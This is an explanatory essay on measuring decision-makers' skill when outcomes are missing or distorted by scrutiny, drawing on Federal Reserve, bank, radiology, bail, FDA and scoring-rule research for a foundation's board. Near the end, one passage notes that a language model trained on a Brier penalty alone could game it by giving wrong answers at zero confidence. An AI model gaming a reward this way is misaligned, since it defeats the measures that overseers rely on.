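The evidence that newcomers hid their disagreement with Greenspan is weaker. Hansen and colleagues predicted agreement from the topics each member talked about, and the estimated effect was about three percentage points. It was statistically significant when they used 40 topics but not when they used 70. It was also not significant with a measure of dissent based on Meade's reading of the transcripts, though that estimate was in the same direction. The drop in questions is larger and more robust, so the best-supported form of conformity is that newcomers took less part in the argument.

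The 48 per cent in the table also isn't strong evidence of extra preparation by itself. As a check, Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis on earlier meetings as if the change had happened in October 1990. They should have found no effect, and only one of their estimates was statistically significant. But the estimated difference in how many numbers newcomers quoted in the economic discussion was 47.5 per cent, almost the same as after the real change. It was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and they attribute it to noise. Newcomers' use of topics about data supports their reading, since it fell in this test but rose by 24 per cent after the real change.

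Quoting numbers is only a proxy for being well informed. A member who expects historians to read the transcript can add a few statistics to a speech without understanding the economy any better.

### Did the newcomers' contributions become more useful?

Hansen and colleagues measured members' influence to test which effect was stronger. A member counts as influential if colleagues tend to talk later about the topics they raise, especially if those colleagues are influential themselves. After 1993, newcomers' influence on the next meeting rose by 0.8 to 5.5 per cent relative to veterans, depending on how the researchers measured similarity between topics. Their influence on Greenspan rose by 1.6 to 12.4 per cent. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of better preparation was at least as important as the harm from conformity.

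Conformity could explain some of this result, however. Policy debates often carry over from one meeting to the next, so a newcomer who sticks to what everyone is already discussing will seem to have anticipated the next meeting. The researchers also measured how much members' remarks in the economic discussion influenced the policy discussion at the same meeting. Conformity is less likely to explain this second result, because newcomers had become less like their colleagues in the economic discussion. Newcomers' influence on the whole committee rose on this measure too, by between 1.8 and 6.7 per cent, but there was little sign that their influence on Greenspan grew. The researchers say that greater influence doesn't by itself show that monetary policy improved.

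Members might also have moved their arguments into private conversations, but Greenspan's visits to governors are unlikely to be the main explanation. He used to see the governors individually before meetings to explain his views, though anecdotes suggest he did not do this with the regional presidents. If these visits explained the results, the effects should be weaker among presidents, but they were stronger. New presidents cut their questions by 81 per cent relative to veterans. Hansen and colleagues suggest that presidents may feel more exposed because they answer to their own banks' boards as well as to the public. The presidents could still have talked to one another by telephone.

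The study identifies the cause fairly well for one that covers a single committee. The news surprised most members, nobody had timed it to suit the debate, and the results were similar when the four members who had found out earlier were excluded. But the study shows the effect of publishing what people say, not of scoring them, since nobody marked their statements right or wrong. As with the surgeons, a delay of several years did not remove the effect.

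The Bank of England has a way to get the benefit with fewer drawbacks. Members of its interest-rate committee customarily debate freely on the first day of a meeting and read prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not of the first. The H Foundation could similarly publish each member's written assessment of an application and keep the discussion private. This would reward preparation without discouraging members from asking questions that might make them look ignorant.

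### When somebody else is about to read the file

Publication made some people on the FOMC more guarded, but the prospect of scrutiny made loan officers at a commercial bank more candid. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) uses the internal records of a large multinational bank in Argentina. Each firm that borrowed from the bank had one loan officer, who recommended how much to lend and rated the firm's risk every month. Ratings ran from 1, for the lowest risk of default, to 3, for the highest, with 4 and 5 for firms already in default or foreclosure. The bank used the ratings to decide how much to lend.

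This gave officers a conflict of interest, because lowering a firm's rating meant warning the bank about a loan they had recommended. Board members who have to say whether their own past votes were right face much the same conflict.

The bank recommended that no officer keep a borrower for more than three years. In practice, an officer who had managed a firm for 34 months had a 58 per cent chance of losing it to a colleague within the next three months. Officers could therefore predict when a handover was likely.

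Hertzberg and colleagues measured how well the ratings predicted default at different points in these three years, after accounting for the ratings other banks gave the same firms. At the end of an officer's first year with a firm, a firm rated 2 was 20 percentage points more likely to default within a year than one rated 1. The difference had disappeared by the end of the second year, but it was 28 points by the end of the third, when a handover was likely.

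The ratings had also become too optimistic during the first two years, and officers corrected this in the third year by lowering the ratings of firms that were more likely to default. The bank then responded more strongly to the ratings and lent more overall. Hertzberg and colleagues estimate that as a handover approached, its lending grew by about 40 per cent relative to other banks' lending to the same firms. This may be because clearer warnings about bad borrowers gave the bank more confidence in the good ones.

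Several checks support the conclusion that the likely handover caused this change. The handover's timing depended only on when the officer had taken on the firm, not on how the firm was doing. The bank's computer rating, which was based on financial statements and repayment history and which officers couldn't adjust, didn't become more informative before a handover. The officers' own ratings improved just as much for firms they ended up keeping, so the threat of a successor was enough to produce the change.

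### Why it is better to confess

The model behind the study explains why officers hide bad news and why a successor changes their minds. In a simplified version with invented numbers, half of all officers are able. Able officers' loans are sound 70 per cent of the time, and other officers' loans 30 per cent. When a loan goes bad, able officers notice 65 per cent of the time and other officers 35 per cent. The next table gives the bank's estimate of the chance that an officer is able, if the bank expects officers to report any problem they notice.

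| What the officer does about a bad loan | Estimated chance that the officer is able |
|---|---|
| Reports it | 44% |
| Hides it, and nobody else will check | 52% |
| Hides it, and a successor finds it | 19% |
| Hides it, and a successor misses it | 59% |

Reporting the problem shows that the officer can spot trouble, but also that the loan was bad. The second effect is stronger, so an officer who expects to keep the file does better to say nothing. A successor has no reason to protect the loan and will find the problem half the time, which makes the first officer look bad at both lending and noticing trouble. When a successor will take over the file, hiding the problem therefore gives the officer an average reputation of 39 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for reporting it.

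The bank's records fit this quite well. Officers who downgraded a firm in their third year with it later managed about 15 per cent fewer firms, while those who did so in their first six months suffered no clear loss. Officers lost much more when a successor exposed the problem than when they reported it themselves. Hertzberg and colleagues put the difference at two to four times in their introduction and four to five times in their detailed results. Both figures are uncertain because successors seldom had anything to expose. Officers made about ten times as many downgrades shortly before a handover as their successors made shortly after one.

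The number of firms an officer manages is an indirect measure of reputation, since the bank might also assign fewer firms to an officer with several borrowers in trouble. But the pattern was absent among the oldest quarter of officers, who had less need to build a reputation, which makes career concerns a more likely explanation. The version that Hertzberg and colleagues published in 2010 reaches the same main conclusions.

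Mandatory rotation can also harm performance, as Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) show with loan records in *Costs of Job Rotation*. They point out that a successor disciplines an officer only if the bank can tell who is responsible for a problem. If the important information is soft, meaning that nobody else can verify it, the officer and the successor can blame each other, and both have less reason to work hard. This is a concern for a foundation, because a judgement about whether a new team will work well together is very soft information.

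The H Foundation could still use the idea by assigning each grant to a new monitor before the board decides whether the original vote was right. The new monitor should probably not be a voting member. At the Argentine bank, successors gained no obvious advantage from criticising old loans. But if the foundation weights votes by hit rate, Bob's share of the voting power rises whenever the board decides that Alice was wrong, so he would be a poor choice to inspect her grants.

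### Weighted votes at Bridgewater

The best-known attempt to weight votes by people's records was made by Bridgewater Associates, an American investment firm that Ray Dalio founded in 1975 and built into the world's largest hedge fund. Dalio calls the method believability-weighted decision-making. In his book *Principles* (2017), he describes believable people as those who have succeeded at something at least three times and can explain how they did it, and he says their opinions on it should count for more than other people's.

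By Dalio's account, much of the information for the weights comes from the Dot Collector, an app employees use during meetings to rate one another on dozens of qualities. Everyone present can see the ratings. The firm combines them with other assessments to produce a profile of each person's strengths and weaknesses. When people vote, the software shows two results, one counting everyone equally and one weighted by believability. If the two agree, the matter is normally settled. If they differ, the group discusses it further and, if that doesn't settle it, usually follows the weighted vote. For some decisions, the person in charge can overrule the weighted vote.

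Showing both results is a sensible feature that HonoreDB's proposal lacks. It lets the group see when the weights changed the result, which is when a mistake in the weights could do harm.

HonoreDB's weights depend on how often each person has been right, whereas the Dot Collector mostly records what colleagues think of one another, often long before anyone knows how a decision will turn out. Someone who speaks confidently or agrees with influential colleagues may therefore get high ratings.

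The problem gets worse if ratings from highly rated people count for more. Suppose a boss's ratings count five times as much as anyone else's. A junior analyst contradicts the boss, who then gives the analyst 3 out of 10, while two colleagues each give 8. The simple average is 6.3, but the weighted average is (5 × 3 + 8 + 8)/7 = 4.4. An analyst who wants influence would learn to agree with the boss, and colleagues who want to look like good judges of people would learn to match the boss's ratings.

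Whether anything like this happened is disputed. In *The Fund* (2023), a critical book about the firm based largely on interviews with former employees, the journalist Rob Copeland reports that staff changed the system to protect Dalio's position. They made his own score the baseline for believability in the most important categories, so that poor ratings from colleagues could not lower it. Copeland also reports that Dalio and a small inner circle controlled the main investment decisions, although the firm said that the best ideas won.

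Dalio dismissed the book as sensational and inaccurate. Lawyers for him and the firm denied that he made the investment decisions alone, and said a system made 98 per cent of them. Former employees who were unhappy at the firm may give a one-sided account of it, but so may Dalio, who designed the method and has promoted it to other organisations.

The firm's investment returns can't show who is right. Weighted voting had little to do with the investments if Copeland is correct, and it would also have had little to decide if, as the lawyers say, a system of rules made nearly all of them. Dalio gave up control of Bridgewater in 2022 and sold his remaining stake in 2025, but too much else changed at the firm and in the markets for later returns to be a better test.

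To test whether the weights helped, researchers would need the votes themselves to check whether the weighted or unweighted result was right more often when the two disagreed. Without that comparison, Bridgewater's experience shows that a large firm can run weighted voting for years, but not that the weights improved its decisions.

### When scrutiny helps

The three cases differ in how clearly they show an effect, and in its direction.

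| | Federal Reserve | Bank in Argentina | Bridgewater |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes on record | Everything members say in meetings | Monthly risk ratings | Colleagues' ratings of one another, and votes |
| Who sees it | The public, after five years | Managers and the next loan officer | Colleagues, usually at once |
| Signs of better judgement | More use of data, and possibly more useful contributions from newcomers | Ratings that predict default much better | Dalio's account only |
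| Signs of distortion | Fewer questions and less debate, especially from newcomers | Officers hide bad news until a handover is near | Copeland's account, which Dalio rejects |
| How well the cause is identified | Fairly well, for one committee | Well | Not at all |

Concern for reputation influenced people at both the central bank and the Argentine bank, but the safest behavior differed. A newcomer on the FOMC could avoid embarrassment by reading out a well-researched statement and then keeping quiet. A loan officer who kept quiet about a problem was at risk, because the colleague who took over the loan might soon find and report it. That colleague also had a fresh view of the loan and no past decision to defend. On the FOMC, nobody later goes through the same evidence to see who should have spoken up.

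It also matters who controls the record. Greenspan couldn't alter what the tapes had picked up, and Argentine loan officers couldn't stop a firm from defaulting by rating it highly. If Copeland is right, the most powerful person at Bridgewater benefited from a change to the formula that was supposed to measure him. A board that scores its own members faces the same temptation, which is a reason to have an outsider keep the records and calculate the weights.

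Even the bank's method works only for loans it made. When an officer refused to lend to a firm, a successor had no loan to inspect, so a mistaken refusal could stay hidden permanently.

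## Estimating skill when rejected cases have no outcome

Several groups of economists have tried to estimate how good people's judgement is from records with many missing outcomes. A hit rate depends both on how well someone can tell good cases from bad ones and on how readily they say yes, so the economists have to separate the two.

### The optimist and her colleague

A participant in the 2012 discussion of HonoreDB's scheme described two board members with very different voting habits. Call them Olga and Norman. Olga, an optimist, approved 80 of her last 100 projects, of which 45 turned out good and 35 bad. She rejected 20, and 19 of those were bad. Norman approved 50, of which 40 were good, and rejected 50, of which 40 were bad. Olga's hit rate is therefore 64 per cent and Norman's is 80. (The commenter put Olga's hit rate on approvals at 68 per cent, but 45 out of 80 is 56.)

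Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, offers a way to compare them more fairly. It assumes that each application leaves the member with an overall impression, which one could write down as a number. Good projects tend to make a better impression than bad ones, but the two groups overlap, and the member approves everything above some cutoff. The measure called d-prime, or d′, is the distance between the average impression of a good project and that of a bad one, in standard deviations. If both sets of impressions follow normal distributions with the same spread, then

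d′ = z(share of good projects approved) − z(share of bad projects approved)

Here z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

| | Good projects approved | z | Bad projects approved | z | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olga | 45 of 46 (97.8%) | 2.02 | 35 of 54 (64.8%) | 0.38 | 1.64 |
| Norman | 40 of 50 (80%) | 0.84 | 10 of 50 (20%) | −0.84 | 1.68 |

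Their hit rates are 16 points apart, but by this measure they are almost equally good at telling good projects from bad. They differ in their approval thresholds. On the same assumptions, Olga approves any project with at least an 11 per cent chance of being good, while Norman requires at least 50 per cent.

The better threshold for the foundation depends on how much a good project is worth. Suppose Olga and Norman judge the same hundred applications, half of them good, and each grant costs 100. Olga would fund about 49 good projects and 32 bad ones, and Norman would fund 40 and 10. If a good project is worth 200, the foundation gains 1,700 by following Olga and 3,000 by following Norman. If a good project is worth 1,000, it gains 40,900 by following Olga and 35,000 by following Norman.

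The commenter was right to want Olga's vote to count for more when she opposes a project than when she supports one. Her yes multiplies the odds that a project is good by only 1.5 (0.978/0.648), but her no divides them by 16. Norman's yes multiplies the odds by four, and his no divides them by four. If the odds start even and the two judge independently, a project that Olga opposes and Norman supports has only a 20 per cent chance of being good, yet under HonoreDB's formula Norman's vote would outweigh Olga's.

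A hundred votes give only an imprecise estimate of d′. Olga rejected only one good project, and if she had rejected none, her d′ would have been infinite. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for her d′ runs from 0.8 to 2.5. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* shows the same difficulty with real data, comparing six examiners who used ultrasound to judge whether growths in a salivary gland were malignant. The best had a d′ of 2.52, with an interval from 2.01 to 3.27, and the weakest had 0.83, with an interval from 0.39 to 1.34. Those two clearly differ, but three others, at 1.48, 1.61 and 1.64, are too close to rank. The two examiners with the lowest d′ were also the most inclined to call a growth malignant.

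### What happened to the other twenty?

To calculate Olga's d′, the foundation has to know how the 20 projects she rejected would have turned out, and usually it won't. This is the *selective labels* problem, in which an organisation sees outcomes only for the cases it approved.

Without outcomes for the rejected projects, we know only that 45 of Olga's 80 approvals succeeded (56 per cent) and 40 of Norman's 50 did (80 per cent). The difference mostly reflects Norman's strictness, because a stricter judge will normally have a higher success rate among approved projects than an equally skilled lenient one.

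The result depends heavily on the missing outcomes. If five of Olga's 20 rejected projects would have been good, instead of one, her d′ would fall from 1.64 to 0.76, less than half of Norman's, even though the foundation would see the same data.

On a board like the H Foundation's, where everyone votes on the same applications, the board can use the outcome of a funded project to score both the members who voted for it and those who voted against it. But it doesn't learn how rejected projects would have turned out, so a member whose favourites always lose the vote gets neither credit nor blame for them.

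A foundation could fill part of this gap by funding some rejected applications at random. If it rejects 200 applications a year and funds ten of them this way, and two of the ten succeed, the best guess is that about 40 of the 200 would have succeeded. That guess is very rough, since the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to about 110, and getting it would cost the foundation ten grants.

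### Strict and lenient judges

American bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. When a judge jails someone, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. Courts can't release defendants at random to find out, but many assign cases to judges almost at random, which is nearly as useful.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) tests whether a computer program can make these predictions better than judges do. The method relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100 and a strict one releases 80. If the court assigns cases at random, the two judges see similar defendants. The researchers can have the program pick the ten who look riskiest among the lenient judge's 90 and treat those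 ten as jailed. That leaves 80 people released under each approach, all with recorded outcomes. If fewer of the program's 80 commit crimes, the program has chosen better than the strict judge.

In one of their simulations, using the program cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people. They also found that the extra defendants released by lenient judges committed about as much crime as one would expect if the judges had picked them at random from those whom stricter judges would have jailed.

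A foundation that assigned applications to members at random could test Alice in the same way. She would read the 80 files that Olga approved, without knowing the results, and drop the 30 she liked least. If more than 40 of the remaining 50 had succeeded, Alice and Olga together would have beaten Norman. Olga would deserve part of the credit, since she had already rejected the 20 projects she thought worst. The program in the bail study also chose from cases that lenient judges had already screened.

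This method lets researchers simulate making a lenient judge stricter, but not making a strict judge more lenient, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. It also requires that lenient and strict judges respond in much the same way to what they notice in the courtroom that isn't in the files. Judges may also care about more than the outcome the researchers count. For example, a judge who worries mainly about violence could look careless in a study that counts every offence equally.

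The economist Ashesh Rambachan later looked for mistakes in such decisions. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, he estimates that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct from defendants' characteristics. This estimate helps show whether a court has a problem, but it doesn't rank individual judges, and a foundation that wants to weight votes needs a ranking of its voters.

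### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

Comparisons between lenient and strict decision-makers often assume equal skill, meaning that everyone ranks cases in the same order and differs only in where they set the cutoff. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) tested this assumption on radiologists who read chest X-rays in the emergency departments of American veterans' hospitals. After exclusions, the data covered about 4.66 million cases and 3,199 radiologists.

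The foundation lacks outcomes for the cases it rejects, but here they are often missing for the patients the doctor diagnoses and treats. If a doctor diagnoses pneumonia and gives antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell later whether the patient really had it. If the doctor sends a patient with pneumonia home untreated, the symptoms will get worse. Chan and colleagues therefore counted a case as missed if the patient left without a diagnosis and received one within the next ten days.

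Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases, whereas they would have missed fewer if all radiologists were equally skilled. Diagnosis rates ran from 8.9 per cent of patients at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 12.3 per cent at the 90th, and miss rates ran from 0.2 to 1.8 per cent.

Suppose two radiologists, Ruth and Sam, each see 1,000 similar patients, of whom 51 have pneumonia, the share Chan and colleagues estimate. Ruth diagnoses 90 patients and misses 5 cases, so she catches 46 and treats 44 people unnecessarily. Sam diagnoses 120 and misses 15, so he catches 36 and treats 84 unnecessarily. Sam both misses more cases and treats more people unnecessarily. The hospital can tell that he is less skilled without knowing that 51 patients were ill, because someone with Ruth's skill who diagnosed 30 more people would have missed no more cases than she did.

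Chan and colleagues turn this into a rule that a radiologist who both diagnoses more patients and misses more cases than another is less skilled. A second rule covers radiologists who diagnose fewer patients but miss more cases. If Sam had diagnosed ten fewer patients than Ruth, strictness alone could have made him miss at most ten more cases. If he had missed 15 more, he would again be less skilled than Ruth.

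A foundation sees the outcomes of approvals, so its equivalent is to count failures per application assessed instead of per project approved. A member who rejects more applications than a colleague and still funds more failures is the worse judge, as long as both receive similar applications. Norman rejected 30 more projects than Olga and funded 25 fewer failures. His 30 extra rejections could have prevented between 0 and 30 failures, so these counts don't show which of them is more skilled.

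Chan and colleagues add a model to get beyond such partial rankings. Each patient has an underlying degree of illness, and the radiologist sees an imprecise signal of it. Skill is the correlation between the signal and the illness, which is 1 for a perfect radiologist and 0 for one who is guessing. Each radiologist also has a preference, which is how much worse they consider a missed case than an unnecessary diagnosis. The table shows the estimates.

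| | 10th percentile | Average | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill (correlation with the patient's true condition) | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Cost of a missed case, relative to an unnecessary diagnosis | 5.60 | 6.71 | 7.91 |

A radiologist who considers a missed case of pneumonia 6.71 times as bad as a false diagnosis should diagnose it whenever its probability is above 1/(1 + 6.71), or 13 per cent. Between the 10th and 90th percentiles of radiologists' preferences, this threshold falls only from 15 to 11 per cent.

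Differences in skill mattered more than differences in preference. If every radiologist had average skill, the variation in diagnosis rates would fall by 39 per cent and the variation in miss rates by 78 per cent. Giving everyone the same preference would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 29 per cent and have no significant effect on miss rates.

Skill also affects how readily a radiologist diagnoses pneumonia. Less skilled radiologists can seldom rule it out, so if they greatly fear missing a case, they diagnose more people. According to the model, making all radiologists apply the same cutoff to what they see would do more harm than good, because the less skilled ones would miss more cases. Pairing radiologists and combining their readings would do much better, closing 35 per cent of the gap between current and perfect results if their errors were independent. That assumption is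 probably too optimistic for colleagues in the same hospital.

Better radiologists tended to be older and to specialise more in chest X-rays. They also tended to spend more time on their reports and write shorter ones. The rank of their medical school made little difference.

These estimates depend heavily on how patients reach radiologists. Scans usually go to whoever is available, so within one hospital, at a given time, assignment should be close to random. Chan and colleagues checked this with 77 characteristics of the patients and their X-ray orders, and found small imbalances. In the 44 hospital groups where patients' ages were evenly spread across radiologists, the imbalances were negligible, and the link between diagnosing more and missing more was even stronger. The study also relies on patients with missed pneumonia returning to a veterans' hospital, and on doctors there recognising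 it the second time. The exact skill figures, unlike the ranking rules, also require assuming that illness and radiologists' impressions follow normal distributions.

Ignoring skill can produce absurd results. The usual method for studying the effects of a decision compares people who happened to get lenient decision-makers with people who happened to get strict ones. Applied to these data, it implies that diagnosing and treating pneumonia makes patients more likely to come back with untreated pneumonia, even though the data had passed the standard checks for using that method.

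### Panels whose mistakes nobody can count

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and medical devices in the United States, takes advice from panels of outside experts. Radiologists' missed cases at least come to light, but nobody has a list of which of the panels' recommendations were right. A drug that never reaches the market has no record of helping or harming its users, and an approved drug can harm patients for years before anyone notices. In *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, Canen and Iaryczower (2024) tried to estimate the panels' accuracy from the transcripts and votes of meetings between 2007 and 2020.

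At these meetings, members question FDA staff and the company behind the product, then vote and explain their votes. Canen and Iaryczower trained a program on the explanations to recognise what counts for and against approval, and used it to score the presenters' answers. They assume the scores follow one normal distribution when a product is safe and effective and another, with a lower average, when it isn't. The observed scores are a mixture of the two, so they can be used to estimate both distributions. Canen and Iaryczower can then use Bayes' rule to estimate, at any point in a meeting, the probability that the product is safe and effective.

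Suppose answers about good products score 1 on average and answers about bad ones score −1, with a standard deviation of 2. Each answer that scores 1 then multiplies the odds that the product is good by about 1.65. If the odds start even, four such answers raise the probability to 88 per cent. A member who votes yes at that point must have a threshold below 88 per cent, while a no vote implies a higher threshold. With enough votes, the researchers can estimate each member's threshold.

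On these estimates, seven of the 15 panels would reach the correct recommendation more than 80 per cent of the time, and four would do so less than half the time. Canen and Iaryczower attribute almost all of the four weak panels' low accuracy to preferences rather than poor information. Each of the four was extremely accurate on either good or bad products and poor on the other kind. For example, a panel might approve nearly all the good products but also many of the bad ones.

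A panel can be as discerning as Norman, with the same d′, and still be wrong more often than right. Suppose 30 of 100 products are good, and the panel sets its threshold so low that it approves virtually all the good ones and 52 of the 70 bad ones. Its recommendations are right 48 times in 100. Its members may be satisfied with that record if they believe that withholding a good treatment is far worse than approving a useless one.

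Canen and Iaryczower also found that members of a panel differed fairly little on any given product, but the same panel demanded much more evidence for some products than for others. This conflicts with the assumption behind d′ that each person has one threshold. A board member who used Norman's threshold for half of their projects and Olga's for the rest would have a d′ of about 1.4, lower than either of them, despite being just as good at telling projects apart.

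The accuracy figures are reliable only if the model is, and the model assumes that members learn everything relevant from the public discussion. If a cardiologist on the panel votes no because of something she has seen in her own patients, the model will attribute her vote to her preferences. The program also learned to recognize good evidence from the members' own explanations, so if every member misunderstood the same kind of trial, it would have learned the misunderstanding too. Giving the panels less time to question presenters made their recommendations considerably less accurate under a wide range of conditions, so this conclusion seems less dependent on the details of the model.

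*Errors in Shareholder Voting* (Blonien, Crane and colleagues, 2021) uses an even bolder assumption to estimate how often shareholder votes reach the wrong result, without knowing which proposals are good. It assumes that some voters are informed and always vote correctly, while the rest vote at random, with odds that need not be even. If 30 per cent of voters are informed, a good proposal gets at least 30 per cent of the vote and a bad one at most 70 per cent. The researchers look for the mix of voters and proposals that best reproduces the observed vote shares. They estimate that 6 per cent of shareholder proposals are bad ones that pass and 21 per cent are good ones that fail.

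Share prices provide the only check on these estimates from outside the model. They fell by about half a percentage point around the announcement of a result when the estimated probability that a bad proposal had passed was one standard deviation higher. Prices showed no clear reaction when good proposals failed, even though this is the more common mistake in the model. Some votes classed as mistakes in the model could also be intentional, because voters may have aims other than raising the share price.

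### A thermometer with nothing to check it against

In *Does this democracy work?* (2025), the philosopher Richard Williams argues that this difficulty is very general. He gives the example of a chemist who needs an accurate thermometer to find out how hot some water is, but needs to know how hot the water is to check the thermometer. Similarly, anyone who wants to know whether elections reliably produce just decisions would need to know which decisions were just.

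A foundation could examine its voting procedure instead of the results, but this is also difficult when outcomes are missing. A well-known theorem shows that a majority is very likely to be right if the voters are sincere, better than chance and independent. Williams points out that it is hard to tell whether real voters meet those conditions without knowing which answers were right. A foundation would have the same problem applying Shapley and Grofman's theorem about vote weights, because the weights depend on how often each member is right.

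Another way is to start from results that nobody disputes. Chemists once treated the boiling point of water as fixed and used it to check their thermometers. A democracy's defenders could similarly ask whether it avoids famine and war. Williams objects that people disagree about which events are bad enough to count, and that a system could avoid disasters and still do badly at everything else. A foundation could start with its few obvious successes and frauds, but spotting the frauds wouldn't show that Alice can tell a good project from a mediocre one.

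Williams prefers the approach chemists eventually took, improving their thermometers and the reference point together. They used imperfect thermometers to discover that the boiling point varied, switched to the steadier temperature of steam, and built better thermometers. A board could similarly use its verdicts to judge its members, then reopen the verdicts that its best members find hard to believe.

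This might work well when members make different errors, but it could also entrench an error that most of them share. Suppose eight of the twelve members underrate applicants without university degrees. The board's verdicts will tend to agree with those eight, whose records will improve, and the members with the best records will see no reason to reopen the verdicts. Chemists had the advantage that the properties of water don't depend on their opinions. A foundation has some of that advantage, because whether a funded clinic opens doesn't depend on what the board thinks of its founder.

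Williams borrows the term "interactive knowledge" from the philosopher Ian Hacking for descriptions that change what they describe. What chemists publish about water doesn't change its temperature. But if experts announce that a democracy works badly, sincere citizens may decide that voting carefully is a waste of time, and the democracy will then work worse.

### When members know how the estimate works

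The radiologists in the study read their X-rays before anyone had estimated their skill this way, so the estimate gave them no reason to behave differently. A foundation that used such an estimate to set vote weights would give its members a reason to change how they vote.

In one respect, d′ would be harder to exploit than a hit rate. Under the model's assumptions, moving the threshold doesn't change a member's expected d′, so Olga wouldn't be penalized for backing long shots, or Norman rewarded for refusing them. The easiest way to raise d′ would be to choose easier applications. A member with a d′ of 1 on difficult applications and 3 on easy ones could triple their score by switching to the easy ones. To prevent this, the foundation would have to assign applications at random and stop members from swapping them.

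The ranking rules also fail when a member is extremely cautious. A member who rejects 95 applications out of 100 and funds five sure successes has no failures on record, and the rules can never show that someone with no failures is less skilled than anyone else. A full model would still estimate the member's skill, but the estimate would come almost entirely from the assumed shape of the distributions. Surgeons could similarly protect their published death rates by taking only the safest cases.

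Even a correct estimate of someone's threshold could mislead the foundation. If Alice began to turn down risky projects to protect her record, the radiologists' model would attribute this to a change in her values, as if she now minded failure more. The foundation might respect that as her considered opinion, even though its own scoring had caused the change.

Estimates based on what people say may be the most fragile. After members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee learned that the public would read their transcripts, they quoted many more numbers. If experts on an FDA panel knew that a program was scoring their discussion, they and the companies presenting to them could learn which phrases it associates with good evidence.

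Some of the changes might be welcome. If the radiologists who took longer over their reports were more skilled because they took longer, rewarding skill could lead others to slow down, just as loan officers in India read more of each file when the stakes were higher. Old records would then underestimate how good people could be. A hospital could test whether rewarding skill improves it by estimating each radiologist's skill before and after announcing that the estimates would affect pay. Independent experts would also need to reread a random sample of scans from both periods, including scans of patients who received antibiotics, to check whether any rise in the estimates reflected better reading.

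## Scoring probabilities, using markets and reviewing the process

Many of the problems with voting records arise because a yes-or-no vote combines a member's forecast with an approval threshold. The foundation could instead ask members for a probability, as some commenters on histocracy suggested.

### Rewarding an honest probability

Suppose David, the board member who likes speculative projects, thinks an application has a 10 per cent chance of success. The foundation wants a score that gives him no reason to report any other figure. The usual choice is the Brier score, which dates from 1950 and comes from weather forecasting. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so a low score is good. If David believes the probability is p and reports r, his expected penalty is

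p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

David's report affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when he reports exactly what he believes. The table shows his options.

| David's forecast | Penalty if the project succeeds | Penalty if it fails | Average penalty if the chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
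| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Squaring matters because David would do best to report zero if the penalty were the plain difference between forecast and result. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if a person always gets the best expected score by reporting what they believe, and only by doing so. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) note in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that there are infinitely many such rules.

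Probabilities solve much of David's original problem. He can now support a project while saying it will probably fail, and he loses little when it does. The foundation can set the approval threshold itself, so it no longer needs to care how bold or cautious David and his colleague Charlie are. If a grant costs 100 and success is worth 2,000, any forecast chance of success above 5 per cent justifies the grant.

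But honest forecasters with perfect knowledge of the odds get different scores if they forecast different projects. The second term, p(1 − p), is 0.09 for a project with a 10 per cent chance and 0.0475 for one with a 95 per cent chance. If David forecasts only the first kind and Charlie only the second, David's average penalty will be nearly twice as high. Members could therefore improve their scores by choosing applications whose outcomes are easy to predict.

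In *Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion*, Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of two weather forecasters. One works in the Atacama Desert, where it hardly ever rains, and the other on Mount Washington, which has some of the world's least predictable weather. The desert forecaster will almost always have the better Brier score, even if the one on the mountain is far more skilled.

Comparing people only on the same cases fixes this, because p(1 − p) is then the same for everyone and cancels out. If Charlie and David both know the odds and forecast every application, they get identical scores. That is the right result, because they differ only in which projects they would fund.

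Luck can still affect the scores. Suppose every project has an even chance of success, and Alice says 50 per cent each time while Bob says 60. After 50 projects, Bob will have the better score about 24 per cent of the time.

Some members will also care about something besides their score. Suppose Bob thinks a friend's project has an even chance of success but says 80 per cent to get it funded. His expected penalty rises by 0.09, which adds less than 0.001 to his average over a hundred forecasts. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules that keep experts honest even when they want a particular decision. To offset Bob's interest, a foundation would need some idea of how much he cares about his friend's grant, which he has a reason to hide.

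Developers of language models face a similar choice of score. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's expected score even when its confidence is only 20 per cent. They suggest stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above 75 per cent. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues trained models to state their confidence, using the usual reward for right answers combined with a Brier penalty. They reported better calibration without a loss of accuracy. The reward for right answers is necessary because a model trained on the Brier penalty alone could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong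 answer and stating zero confidence in it. Similarly, a board member could get a good Brier score by forecasting only hopeless applications.

### Prizes for coming first

Under a proper score, people who want the best expected score will report their probabilities honestly, but many forecasting projects reward whoever ranks highest. The Good Judgment Project, a tournament on world politics, named its top 2 per cent "superforecasters" and paid for them to travel to a conference. A board might similarly give a casting vote to the member with the best record.

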